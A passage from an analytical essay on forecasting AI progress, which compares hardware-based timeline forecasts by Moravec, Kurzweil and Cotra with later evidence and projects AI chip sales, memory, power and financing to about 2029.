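| Ten billion human brains | 1 cent | 2059 | 7 months |

The doubling times follow from Kurzweil's prices and dates, and they shorten because he expected exponential growth to speed up. In 2023 the fastest consumer graphics card was Nvidia's RTX 4090, which cost $1,599, or about $950 in 2001 dollars. It performed 0.83 × 10^14 operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic, 1/240 of Kurzweil's figure. Even in 8-bit arithmetic, it reached about 1/30 of that figure.

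A factor of 240 is almost eight doublings. If price-performance keeps doubling every 2 to 2.5 years, $1,000 will buy Kurzweil's brain equivalent in about 2040. Moravec used the steady rate of the past and a lower target, and both choices helped his forecast. Like Bostrom, Kurzweil allowed extra time for software. In 2002 he publicly bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to imitate a person in conversation. AI could pass the test by then even though his hardware forecast failed.

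### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil all asked how much computing power it takes to run a mind. Since about 2010, however, the leading AI systems have been neural networks that learn from data, and training one takes an enormous amount of computation. At Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second, a brain performs 10^23 operations in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. OpenAI used roughly that much computation to train GPT-3, its leading language model of 2020, which was far from matching an adult's abilities. Either the brain does more computation than Moravec thought, or current methods learn less efficiently than people do.

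In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report estimating the computation needed to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She used several biological quantities as reference points, or anchors, including the computation a brain performs while growing up and all the computation done by animal brains during evolution. The anchors she weighted most heavily assumed a neural network about as capable as a brain, trained with 2020 methods on tasks lasting from seconds to years. Cotra combined the anchors into a probability distribution. According to Kokotajlo, she gave about even odds that 10^35 operations, a trillion times the computation used to train GPT-3, would be enough with 2020 methods.

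She then estimated when someone could afford the computation. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of articles on the role of computing in such forecasts, sets out her assumptions. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes how she multiplied three quantities together, each of which grows exponentially at first and then levels off:

| Quantity | Growth | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | A million times the 2020 level, by 2100 |
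| Spending on one training run | Rises from about $1 million | 1% of the largest economy's GDP |
| Efficiency of algorithms | Computation needed halves every 2 to 3 years | 10 to 100,000 times, depending on the anchor |

The first row is the hardware trend. Computation per dollar had grown by about twelve powers of ten in the previous sixty years, doubling every 18 months. Cotra assumed it would grow more slowly, by about six powers of ten over the next eighty years.

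Cotra also sketched where the next twenty years of improvement might come from. More efficient transistors would contribute a factor of 3 and chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6. Slower progress would let manufacturers spread research costs over longer production runs, cut their prices and gain from economies of scale, for three further factors of 2. Together these make

3 × 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 144

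and a 144-fold gain in twenty years is a doubling every 2.8 years, close to her assumed rate. This was a partial engineering check on the trend, since it named sources of improvement without giving dates or devices. The rate itself has held up well, since AI chips have improved at about that pace or slightly faster.

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040 and attributed the change mainly to further thought and discussion rather than to events.

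### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argued that more careful estimates could not make this kind of forecast reliable. The date of AI depends on how much computing power is available and how much a mind requires, and the requirement falls as researchers learn more about building minds. AI arrives when the available computing power meets the requirement. Forecasters have a regular graph of available computing power, but to predict the date they would also need a graph of researchers' knowledge and a way to convert that knowledge into a computing requirement, and they have neither.

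Yudkowsky compared the method with predicting that AI will arrive when computers can draw about 20 watts, the power a brain runs on. Nobody would predict this, because chips and neurons obviously use energy differently. He thought that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how either produces intelligence.

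He also tested the assumption more concretely, against the history of AI methods. If the computation needed for a task halves every two to three years, a task in 2021 needed about a fiftieth of the computation it needed in 2006. Someone using only 2006 methods and 50 times the computing power should then have been able to match any AI achievement of 2021. That is plainly false, because researchers in the mid-2000s had no good way to turn much more computation into one much better model. In 2007, the leading entry in a well-known contest to predict film ratings instead averaged 107 separate models.

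Yudkowsky expected a calculation based on the methods of 2020 to overstate what AI would need in later decades, because researchers look for the method that works with the fewest resources. He declined to name a year but said that his own expectations centred well before 2050. He also noted Platt's law, an old joke that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away, as Cotra's median did.

The objection is strongest against Moravec's 1988 forecast and Bostrom's 1997 forecast. Nobody then knew how to turn a supercomputer's computing power into general intelligence, so there were no past results from which to estimate how much would be needed. Comparing computers with brains gave a figure, but nothing connected it to the work AI researchers would have to do.

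### The replies

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on AI forecasting, replied below the essay that hardware deserves the most attention because it has changed the most. Computing power had grown by many powers of ten, while human effort on AI had grown by only a few. Better algorithms also depend partly on hardware, since researchers need computers to test ideas and many new methods work only on large machines.

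Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, answered that research effort determines how fast algorithms improve, so a constant number of researchers can still produce large improvements. She asked whether any affordable amount of computing power would let older chess methods match Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, or let 1960s-style chatbots compete with GPT-3.

Christiano's chess data bear on both arguments. He compared Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, a strong program released two decades later. Someone with the modern program could have won in 1995 using about one-fiftieth of the computation, while someone running the old program on modern hardware could have won with less than a thousandth of the spending on computing. By that measure, hardware improved far more than software. The result reverses if the goal is to reach the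 standard of 2015, because the old program gains so little from extra computation that almost no amount of hardware would be enough.

How much algorithms contribute therefore depends on the difficulty of the task. Old methods can often do an old task with moderately more computation, but no realistic amount would let them do a new one. Mark Xu, another participant, suggested that each algorithm has a range in which more computation helps, and that new algorithms mainly extend that range. If researchers always find the next algorithm in time, performance can rise smoothly with computation even though no single method could produce the whole rise.

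This distinction turned out to matter more to Cotra's forecast than anything about hardware. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed her work in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), drawing on John Crox's 2025 assessment of a later model based on hers. Her assumptions about spending and computation per dollar were close to what happened between 2020 and 2025, but she had expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, and it improved by about 200%, or threefold.

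Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research" on that part. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that by 2019 researchers needed 44 times less computation to match a system from 2012, a halving every 16 months or an improvement of 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate, a halving every two to three years, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on general ability. Alexander draws the opposite conclusion from later work, because matching an old image classifier had become an easy task and progress is much faster on the hardest tasks.

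"Effective compute" is computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Alexander says it was forecast to grow 3.6 times a year but actually grew 10.7 times a year. Dividing the forecast 3.6 by 1.3, to remove the 30% growth in algorithmic efficiency, leaves growth of 2.8 times a year in computation itself. The table shows how long it takes to grow a trillionfold from 2020, roughly the increase from GPT-3 to Cotra's 10^35.

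| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast growth in computation and algorithms | 3.6 times | 22 | 2042 |
| Algorithms improve 68% a year, as in the image study | 4.7 times | 18 | 2038 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 8.3 times | 13 | 2033 |
| Actual growth in both | 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

Cotra's own median was later than the date in the first row because she expected growth to slow as each quantity approached its limit. Correcting only the figure for algorithms removes nine of the ten years between the first row and the last. When Crox put the measured values into the later model, the result was 2030.

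Marius Hobbhahn of the research organisation Apollo Research had pointed out that Cotra used single values for how fast prices fell and algorithms improved. Using a range for each would have improved the forecast by giving more weight to early dates. She had put less than a 10% chance on AI arriving as early as the typical forecaster was predicting in early 2026.

Another critic, the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist, thought that the whole model depended on Moore's Law continuing. That overstates the role of hardware. The price-performance of AI chips improves by 32% to 49% a year, which accounts for only 12% to 17% of the actual growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from larger budgets and better algorithms. Alexander also expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive before Moore's Law breaks down. That is reasonable if "Moore's Law" refers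 to price-performance, but growth in transistor density has already slowed a lot.

The evidence since 2020 partly supports both Cotra and Yudkowsky. No new kind of AI has made effective compute useless as a measure, and systems have kept improving as effective compute grew. Yudkowsky suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, which now looks too pessimistic, although developers have also added new training methods. But he was right that Cotra's date was too late and that the compute requirement would fall as researchers learned more.

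Cotra also had an advantage over Moravec and Bostrom because, by 2020, researchers had measured how neural networks improve with more computation. The route from hardware to AI was therefore partly known, so a forecaster could estimate the conversion and later correct it, which was not possible with a brain estimate from 1988.

### How the forecasts look in late 2026

Recent forecasts mostly extrapolate AI capabilities directly, without using hardware trends. In October, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

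The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Todd also forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

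Todd's scores show that Cotra's error was in the usual direction, though they don't test the old hardware forecasts directly, since none of them concerns a date calculated from computing power. They also show how a trend forecast can fail when the trend has recently changed. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a value halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the faster rate continued.

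Other assessments are more favorable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close. Respondents expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 and the result was 40.7%, though they were about 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Their forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's for a year later, so forecasts depend on who makes them as well as on the method.

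AI progress has also been slower than some forecasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, checked its numerical predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July as more data came in. Todd's range is 70% to 90%. The scenario underestimated revenue, however. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

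Cotra has since moved the emphasis from hardware to research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR attributed most of the continuing speed-up to AI doing research.

Cotra reasons that if computing keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. The industry-wide figures in Alexander's review imply a similar multiple, about 3.2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so their own work must speed up by more than that, perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold. Cotra writes that if each acceleration keeps leading to more, simple extrapolation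 gives superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation is based on one company's recent pace, and progress could slow if experiments become the bottleneck.

Yudkowsky had raised this possibility at a talk in about 2004, when he asked Kurzweil why Moore's Law would continue at its usual pace for decades after computers matched people and could do research themselves. Kurzweil replied that their research was what would keep the trend going. METR's finding supports Yudkowsky's view for algorithms, but Kurzweil could still be right about the pace of hardware, because chip factories take years to build.

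## Forecasting AI computing power in 2026

Companies and governments need to know how much computing power will exist, whatever role hardware plays in the progress of AI. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. That is much faster than the growth in any version of Moore's Law, and more than half of it comes from buyers spending more.

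The growth rate has already changed once. In 2023 computing power grew roughly sixfold, a surge that Epoch AI connects with the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and with sales of Nvidia's H100. A forecaster who extended that rate from the start of 2024 to mid-2026 would have expected growth of 6^2.5, or 88 times. At 2.5 times a year, growth over the same period is 10 times, so the forecast would have been nine times too high. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the evidence as not statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown could reflect a lull between generations of chips.

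### The factors behind the growth rate

The computing power available to AI is a product:

number of chips × speed per chip at a fixed precision × gain from lower precision × share of chips in use

The yearly growth factors multiply in the same way. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and finds that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months. The number of chips in them and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, which multiplies to 2.56.

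The split is much less even over short periods. Epoch AI publishes quarterly estimates of chip sales, in which an "H100-equivalent" is a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100. Adding up the entries for Nvidia and Google gives this comparison:

| Nvidia and Google AI chips sold | Third quarter of 2023 | Third quarter of 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 660,000 | 1,624,000 | 2.5 times |
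| Computing power, H100-equivalents | 394,000 | 1,015,000 | 2.6 times |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.60 | 0.62 | 1.05 times |
| Cost of the chips | $9.9 billion | $25.2 billion | 2.5 times |
| Power draw of the chips | 315 MW | 846 MW | 2.7 times |

In that year nearly all the growth came from selling more chips. The average speed per chip is a little misleading, because by 2024 a sixth of the chips were H20s, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with US export rules. Excluding Nvidia's chips for China, speed per chip rose 26%, mostly because H100s replaced older A100s, but computing power per dollar still rose only 7%.

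Then Nvidia's Blackwell generation arrived and speed per chip jumped. Google's chips also got faster in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third fiscal quarter, about 65% more than in the second, and their total computing power doubled. Speed per chip therefore rose about 21% in three months (2 ÷ 1.65 ≈ 1.21). Growth in speed per chip measured over a single year depends mainly on whether a new generation came out that year.

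The count also depends on numerical precision. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed throughout, so its series does not rise merely because people switch to shorter numbers, but it can rise when designers favour 8-bit circuits over others. Vladimir Nesov notes, in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, that Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, runs 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, while for older chips the ratio was 2. When Rubin sales enter the record, the improvement per chip will therefore be 2.2 times as large in an 8-bit count as in a 16-bit count. Nvidia had not recognised any Rubin revenue by July 2026, so the estimate of 2.5 times a year does not yet include this effect.

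Speed per chip at a fixed precision is the factor that resembles Moore's Law, because its growth comes from engineering and tends to persist from one generation to the next. But little of that growth comes from rising transistor density, which is Moore's Law in the strict sense. TSMC's plans imply that density will grow about 6% a year until 2029. On a logarithmic scale, where growth factors add up, that would account for only 7% of a 2.5-fold yearly increase. The rest of the gain per chip comes from larger packages and from circuits better suited to AI.

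### Separating technology from spending

For anyone with a budget, price-performance (speed per inflation-adjusted dollar) is more useful than speed per chip, because a package with twice the silicon costs more. Dividing the growth in computing power by Epoch AI's latest estimate of growth in price-performance, 49% a year, leaves the part due to spending:

2.5 ÷ 1.49 = 1.68

So spending on chips grew about 68% a year. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 56% of the growth in computing power and price-performance for the other 44%. The 90% interval for price-performance growth is 36% to 66% a year, and spending's share would be 66% at the low end of that interval and 45% at the high end.

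Spending accounted for a larger share of the growth in the systems Pilz and colleagues studied. Hardware cost doubled every 12 months while performance doubled every nine, so spending supplied 9/12, or 75%, of the growth. Performance per dollar improved by only about 26% a year. The 26% covers only the leading machines from 2019 to 2025, whereas the 49% covers all AI chips sold during a period that includes the move to Blackwell. A cautious forecaster would use a rate between the two for forecasts longer than a few years.

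Some of the measured gain in price-performance comes from how prices are recorded, not from better technology. Epoch AI records what customers pay for Nvidia chips but what Google pays its suppliers for TPUs. In the sales data for late 2024, one H100-equivalent cost $25,000 as an H100 and about $4,400 as a TPU v6e, partly because the H100 price includes Nvidia's profit margin. If TPUs make up a growing share of sales, measured price-performance improves even if neither company's chips do. From 2026, it could worsen even if the chips don't, because Google now sells TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic, and Epoch AI plans to count the prices they pay.

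### Three years ahead

The table shows three-year projections under different assumptions about spending, all with price-performance continuing to improve 49% a year. In the middle row, annual spending growth halves from 68% to 34%.

| Spending on chips | Yearly growth in computing power sold | Quarterly sales after three years | Total installed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 68% a year | 2.5 times | 16 times | 16 times |
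| Grows 34% a year | 2.0 times | 8 times | 10 times |
| Stays flat | 1.5 times | 3.3 times | 6 times |

If spending grows half as fast, quarterly sales of computing power will be half as large by the end of the forecast, or will reach a given level a year later. The growth rate of price-performance matters about as much. If spending keeps growing 68% a year, quarterly sales will grow 12-fold at the low end of Epoch AI's interval for price-performance growth and 22-fold at the high end.

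The last column differs because chips already sold keep working. If sales have grown 2.5 times a year for a long time, everything ever sold equals

1 ÷ ln 2.5 = 1.09 years

of sales at the current rate. With flat spending, three years of further sales would add 5.8 times the current yearly rate, so the total would be 6.9 ÷ 1.09, or 6.3 times today's. (This ignores chips that wear out or that owners retire.) Installed capacity therefore responds slowly to a fall in spending. A forecaster who watches only the total will notice a slowdown late.

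### Why capacity for running agents grew faster

In November 2026 Epoch AI published a second estimate that looks inconsistent with the first. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026. Inference means running a trained model.

Part of the difference is in what the two figures count. The 2.5 is the yearly growth of quarterly sales since 2024, while the 4.6 covers all chips sold to date, over one year. Counted in 8-bit computing power, that total grew 2.6 times in the same year, so the change from sales to stock explains almost none of the gap. The remaining factor is

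4.6 ÷ 2.6 = 1.8

and it comes from measuring what agents need. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed.

Memory matters because, for each word or word fragment a language model produces, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, along with stored results from the conversation so far. They read the parameters once for a whole batch of conversations, but must read the stored results separately for each one. SemiAnalysis explains that the stored results from agents' very long conversations fill the fast memory beside the processor, so operators move some of them to slower memory or other machines, and the links between chips start to limit performance.

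A simplified example shows how a new chip can improve more at this work than at arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and reads it at 3.35 terabytes per second. The B300, released in 2025, has 288 gigabytes, reads it at 8 terabytes per second, and does 8-bit arithmetic a little over twice as fast as the H100. In this example, a model takes up 400 gigabytes and each agent's conversation takes up 10.

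| | Eight H100s | Eight B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 640 GB | 2,304 GB |
| Room for agents | 24 | 190 |
| Time to read everything once | 24 milliseconds | 36 milliseconds |
| Output, fragments per second | 1,000 | 5,300 |

Output rises more than fivefold, although the chips read memory only 2.4 times as fast, because the newer machine serves eight times as many agents each time it reads the parameters. Most of this gain cannot be repeated, because once the parameters are a small part of what the chips read, more memory adds output only if reading speed rises too. Epoch AI expects the growth in agent capacity to slow.

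Which figure to use also depends on the workload. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on hardware for agents, found that agent workloads vary widely in how much memory they need for each unit of arithmetic, depending on the task and the model's design. The 2.6 figure is the better one for a company training models to plan with. The 4.6 figure is closer for a company running many agents, though it describes only a single year.

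### Memory, packaging and factories

Past growth in the number of chips says little about whether suppliers can make the next million. Each AI chip needs a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a packaging step that joins them, and the scarcest of these sets the limit:

chips produced = the smallest of (processors made, HBM made ÷ HBM per chip, packages made)

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), rather than processor dies, were the bottlenecks in 2025. TSMC could therefore have expanded its most advanced factories that year without increasing the output of AI chips. A forecaster who tracked only process nodes would have missed these bottlenecks.

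The same formula shows a tradeoff between making more chips and making chips that are better for agents, because the better chips need more memory. A B300, for example, uses 3.6 times as much HBM as an H100. If HBM output grows 70% in a year while the memory on each chip grows 50%, suppliers can make only 1.7 ÷ 1.5 = 1.13 times as many chips. Extrapolating past growth in chip numbers and in memory per chip separately can therefore imply more HBM than memory makers can supply.

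In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) based their forecast on this bottleneck. They took projected HBM shipments from 2025 to 2027, worked out how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips that memory could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. The computing power produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. This kind of engineering forecast should replace a trend, because memory makers must decide on factories and equipment well before they ship anything. The forecast is for chips made, some of which could sit idle if data centres are delayed.

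### Electric power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025. Those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting servers, cooling and the rest of the data centre.

If computing power grows 2.5 times a year, electricity demand depends on how fast efficiency improves. In the supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues studied, power needs doubled every year, which would turn 10 gigawatts into 80 over three years. The efficiency of Nvidia's data-centre chips improves faster, with operations per joule growing about 55% a year. At that rate, power demand would grow 1.6 times a year and reach 42 gigawatts over the same period.

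About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If that share holds, American AI chips would need 30 to 58 gigawatts by the end of 2028, or roughly 6% to 12% of the country's average electricity use today. No physical limit rules that out, but the timing depends on when particular sites get turbines, transformers and grid connections. Forecasters can look up the lead times for these, which they can't infer from a trend in power use.

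Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a 3.3-fold increase each year. Total chip sales grew more slowly, so part of this growth came from concentrating chips in fewer places. The rate for the largest site can be used to estimate how big a single training run could be, but it is too high to use as a forecast of the world's total computing power.

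### Finance

Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. If it grew by 68% a year, the same rate as spending on chips, it would reach $4.7 trillion after three years, about 4% of the world's current output. At half that growth rate, it would reach $2.4 trillion.

The companies paying for most of this growth are running out of current income to fund it. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point, they have to borrow, sell shares or use savings. Growth can continue, but it will depend on lenders and investors, who can change their minds much faster than a factory can change its output.

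Demand could sustain investment in computing power. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for text from AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Buyers short of chips will pay more for them, which supports further investment but also lets chipmakers raise prices, lowering price-performance. Spending and price-performance, the two factors in the earlier calculation, are therefore not independent, and a forecast that combines high spending with rapidly falling prices needs a reason why a shortage would not raise prices.

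Individual companies are growing faster than the industry. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. These rates cannot last. As a rough comparison, Anthropic's yearly rate of $40 billion is 4% of the $1 trillion total. If the company kept growing fourfold a year while the total grew 1.68 times a year, the ratio would reach 23% in two years and 54% in three. AI companies can outgrow the supply of chips only while other users hold most of them. Epoch AI thinks that other users still do, and that once AI companies have taken up those chips, keeping up the pace would take "dramatic economic changes".

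The table gathers the limits and the knowledge that each one calls for.

| Factor | Main limits | What to use in a forecast to 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Memory, packaging, finance | Suppliers' planned output and buyers' budgets |
| Speed per chip | Density, package size, heat | Chipmakers' announced products, then the trend |
| Gain from lower precision | Too few bits to remain accurate | A one-time gain for each halving |
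| Share in use | Power and data centres | Sites under construction |

Only speed per chip has a trend worth falling back on once the plans run out.

### AI 2027 and the AI Futures model

The *AI 2027* scenario came with a separate forecast of computing power by Romeo Dean. Dean expected the world's total to grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, from 10 million to 100 million H100-equivalents. He reached this by splitting the growth much as above, with chips improving 1.35 times a year and the quantity produced growing 1.65 times:

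1.35 × 1.65 = 2.2 times a year

The forecast can be scored in part:

| | AI 2027 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total at the end of 2025 | About 18 million | More than 15 million |
| Yearly growth | 2.25 times | 2.6 times, year to mid-2026 |
| Total at the end of 2027 | 100 million | About 100 million if growth continues |

The 18 million comes from applying Dean's growth rate for nine months. The last entry, 15 million × 2.6², is an extrapolation. Both counts express very different chips as H100 equivalents and may use different conversions, so a gap of a fifth in the level means little. The hardware forecast is doing well so far, and clearly better than the scenario's timetable for AI research, where progress has been at about 75% of the predicted pace. Because the period was so short, Dean could rely on chips that manufacturers had already planned, much as the default argument recommends.

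The scenario's forecast estimates the supply of chips and then divides it among companies and uses. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published a new model that instead takes the growth of computing power for training and experiments as an input. The model assumes that this growth will slow in later years as investment reaches limits, and it focuses on how automated research would speed up algorithms. It leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up chip design and production.

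That omission makes little difference to a forecast for the next two or three years, when hardware will come from designs and factories already under way. It could matter a great deal over ten years. The assumption of slower growth can't be tested yet, because most of the predicted slowdown is still in the future. But constant growth of 2.5 times a year would mean an almost ten-thousandfold increase in ten years. No plausible combination of budgets and price-performance could deliver that without a transformed economy, so some slowdown is the better default assumption.

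### AI in chip design

AI already helps design chips. Google has used AlphaChip, a machine-learning system that arranges blocks of circuits, on several generations of TPU. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. AlphaEvolve had also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

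Against growth of 2.5 times a year, a one-time gain of 0.7% is worth

ln 1.007 ÷ ln 2.5 = 0.0076 years

or just under three days. Many such gains could add up, but there is no sign of them in the hardware rates so far. Sales have grown no faster since 2024, and TSMC's plans imply slow growth in density until 2029. Price-performance did speed up after mid-2024, but the increase came with Blackwell, which Nvidia had designed before AI agents could do much engineering work.

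This is weak evidence about the future because a new AI chip typically takes two years or more to go from early design to volume production, so the agents of 2026 could hardly affect sales before 2028. Even then, faster design would not produce more memory or packaging. AI is likely to help sooner by improving the software that runs on chips so that it uses a larger share of their peak speed. Epoch AI's count would not include that gain because it measures only peak speed.

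### When algorithms contribute most of the progress

Accurate hardware forecasts are less useful for predicting when AI will reach a given capability if progress comes mainly from sources other than hardware. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and Kaplan writes that public estimates have typically been too high.

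Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same point that day. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that better training methods let a model reach a higher level with the same or less computation. In many cases the models used far less than 10^26 operations, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

These figures are lower than public estimates. Epoch AI had estimated that the computation used to train leading language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020, and that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Nesov points out that the word "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10^26 operations. The statement also covers only one company. But Anthropic knows how much computation its own training runs used, while outsiders have to infer it from chips, prices and speeds.

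A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy roughly 100,000 H100s for a month, if each chip worked at 40% of its 16-bit peak and so performed about 10^21 operations in that time. This is under 1% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, so the total number of chips did not determine when these models appeared.

We can calculate the effect on a hardware-based date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Suppose an ability needs ten times the effective compute of today's models, and the compute available for training grows as fast as chip sales.

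| | Computation grows 2.5 times a year | Computation grows 2.0 times a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware alone | 2.5 years | 3.3 years | 10 months |
| Hardware and algorithms | 0.85 years | 0.93 years | 1 month |

Leaving out algorithms makes the forecast more than a year and a half too late. Once they are included, even a substantial error about hardware moves the date by only a month. The main uncertainty is then the rate of algorithmic progress, which people measure less well than chip sales. Using the threefold yearly improvement in Alexander's review would give 1.1 years instead of 0.85, a bigger change than slower hardware causes.

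backslashN worries about the same arithmetic because many proposed international agreements rely on monitoring large amounts of computation. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take under 2 × 10^25 a year later, and far more groups could train it without being noticed.

It would still be a mistake to treat algorithms as a separate trend that would continue without more chips. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

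(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If the supply of computing power were half as large as expected, with labour unchanged, software progress would be 27% slower than expected (0.5^0.45 = 0.73). Tadepalli argues that METR gave AI labour too much credit for the recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR attributed 80% of it to AI, but that share falls to less than half after allowing for the growth in the company's research computing power. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the conclusion does not depend on this particular equation.

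Some algorithms also bring large gains only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves about 10% at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Someone measuring progress would credit the fourfold gain to the algorithm, although it also required the hardware for the larger run. Davidson thinks the effect is small if companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, because the scale of training changes little in that time. Over a forecast of ten or twenty years, the scale changes by many powers of ten, which makes it less certain how much progress to credit to hardware and how much to algorithms.
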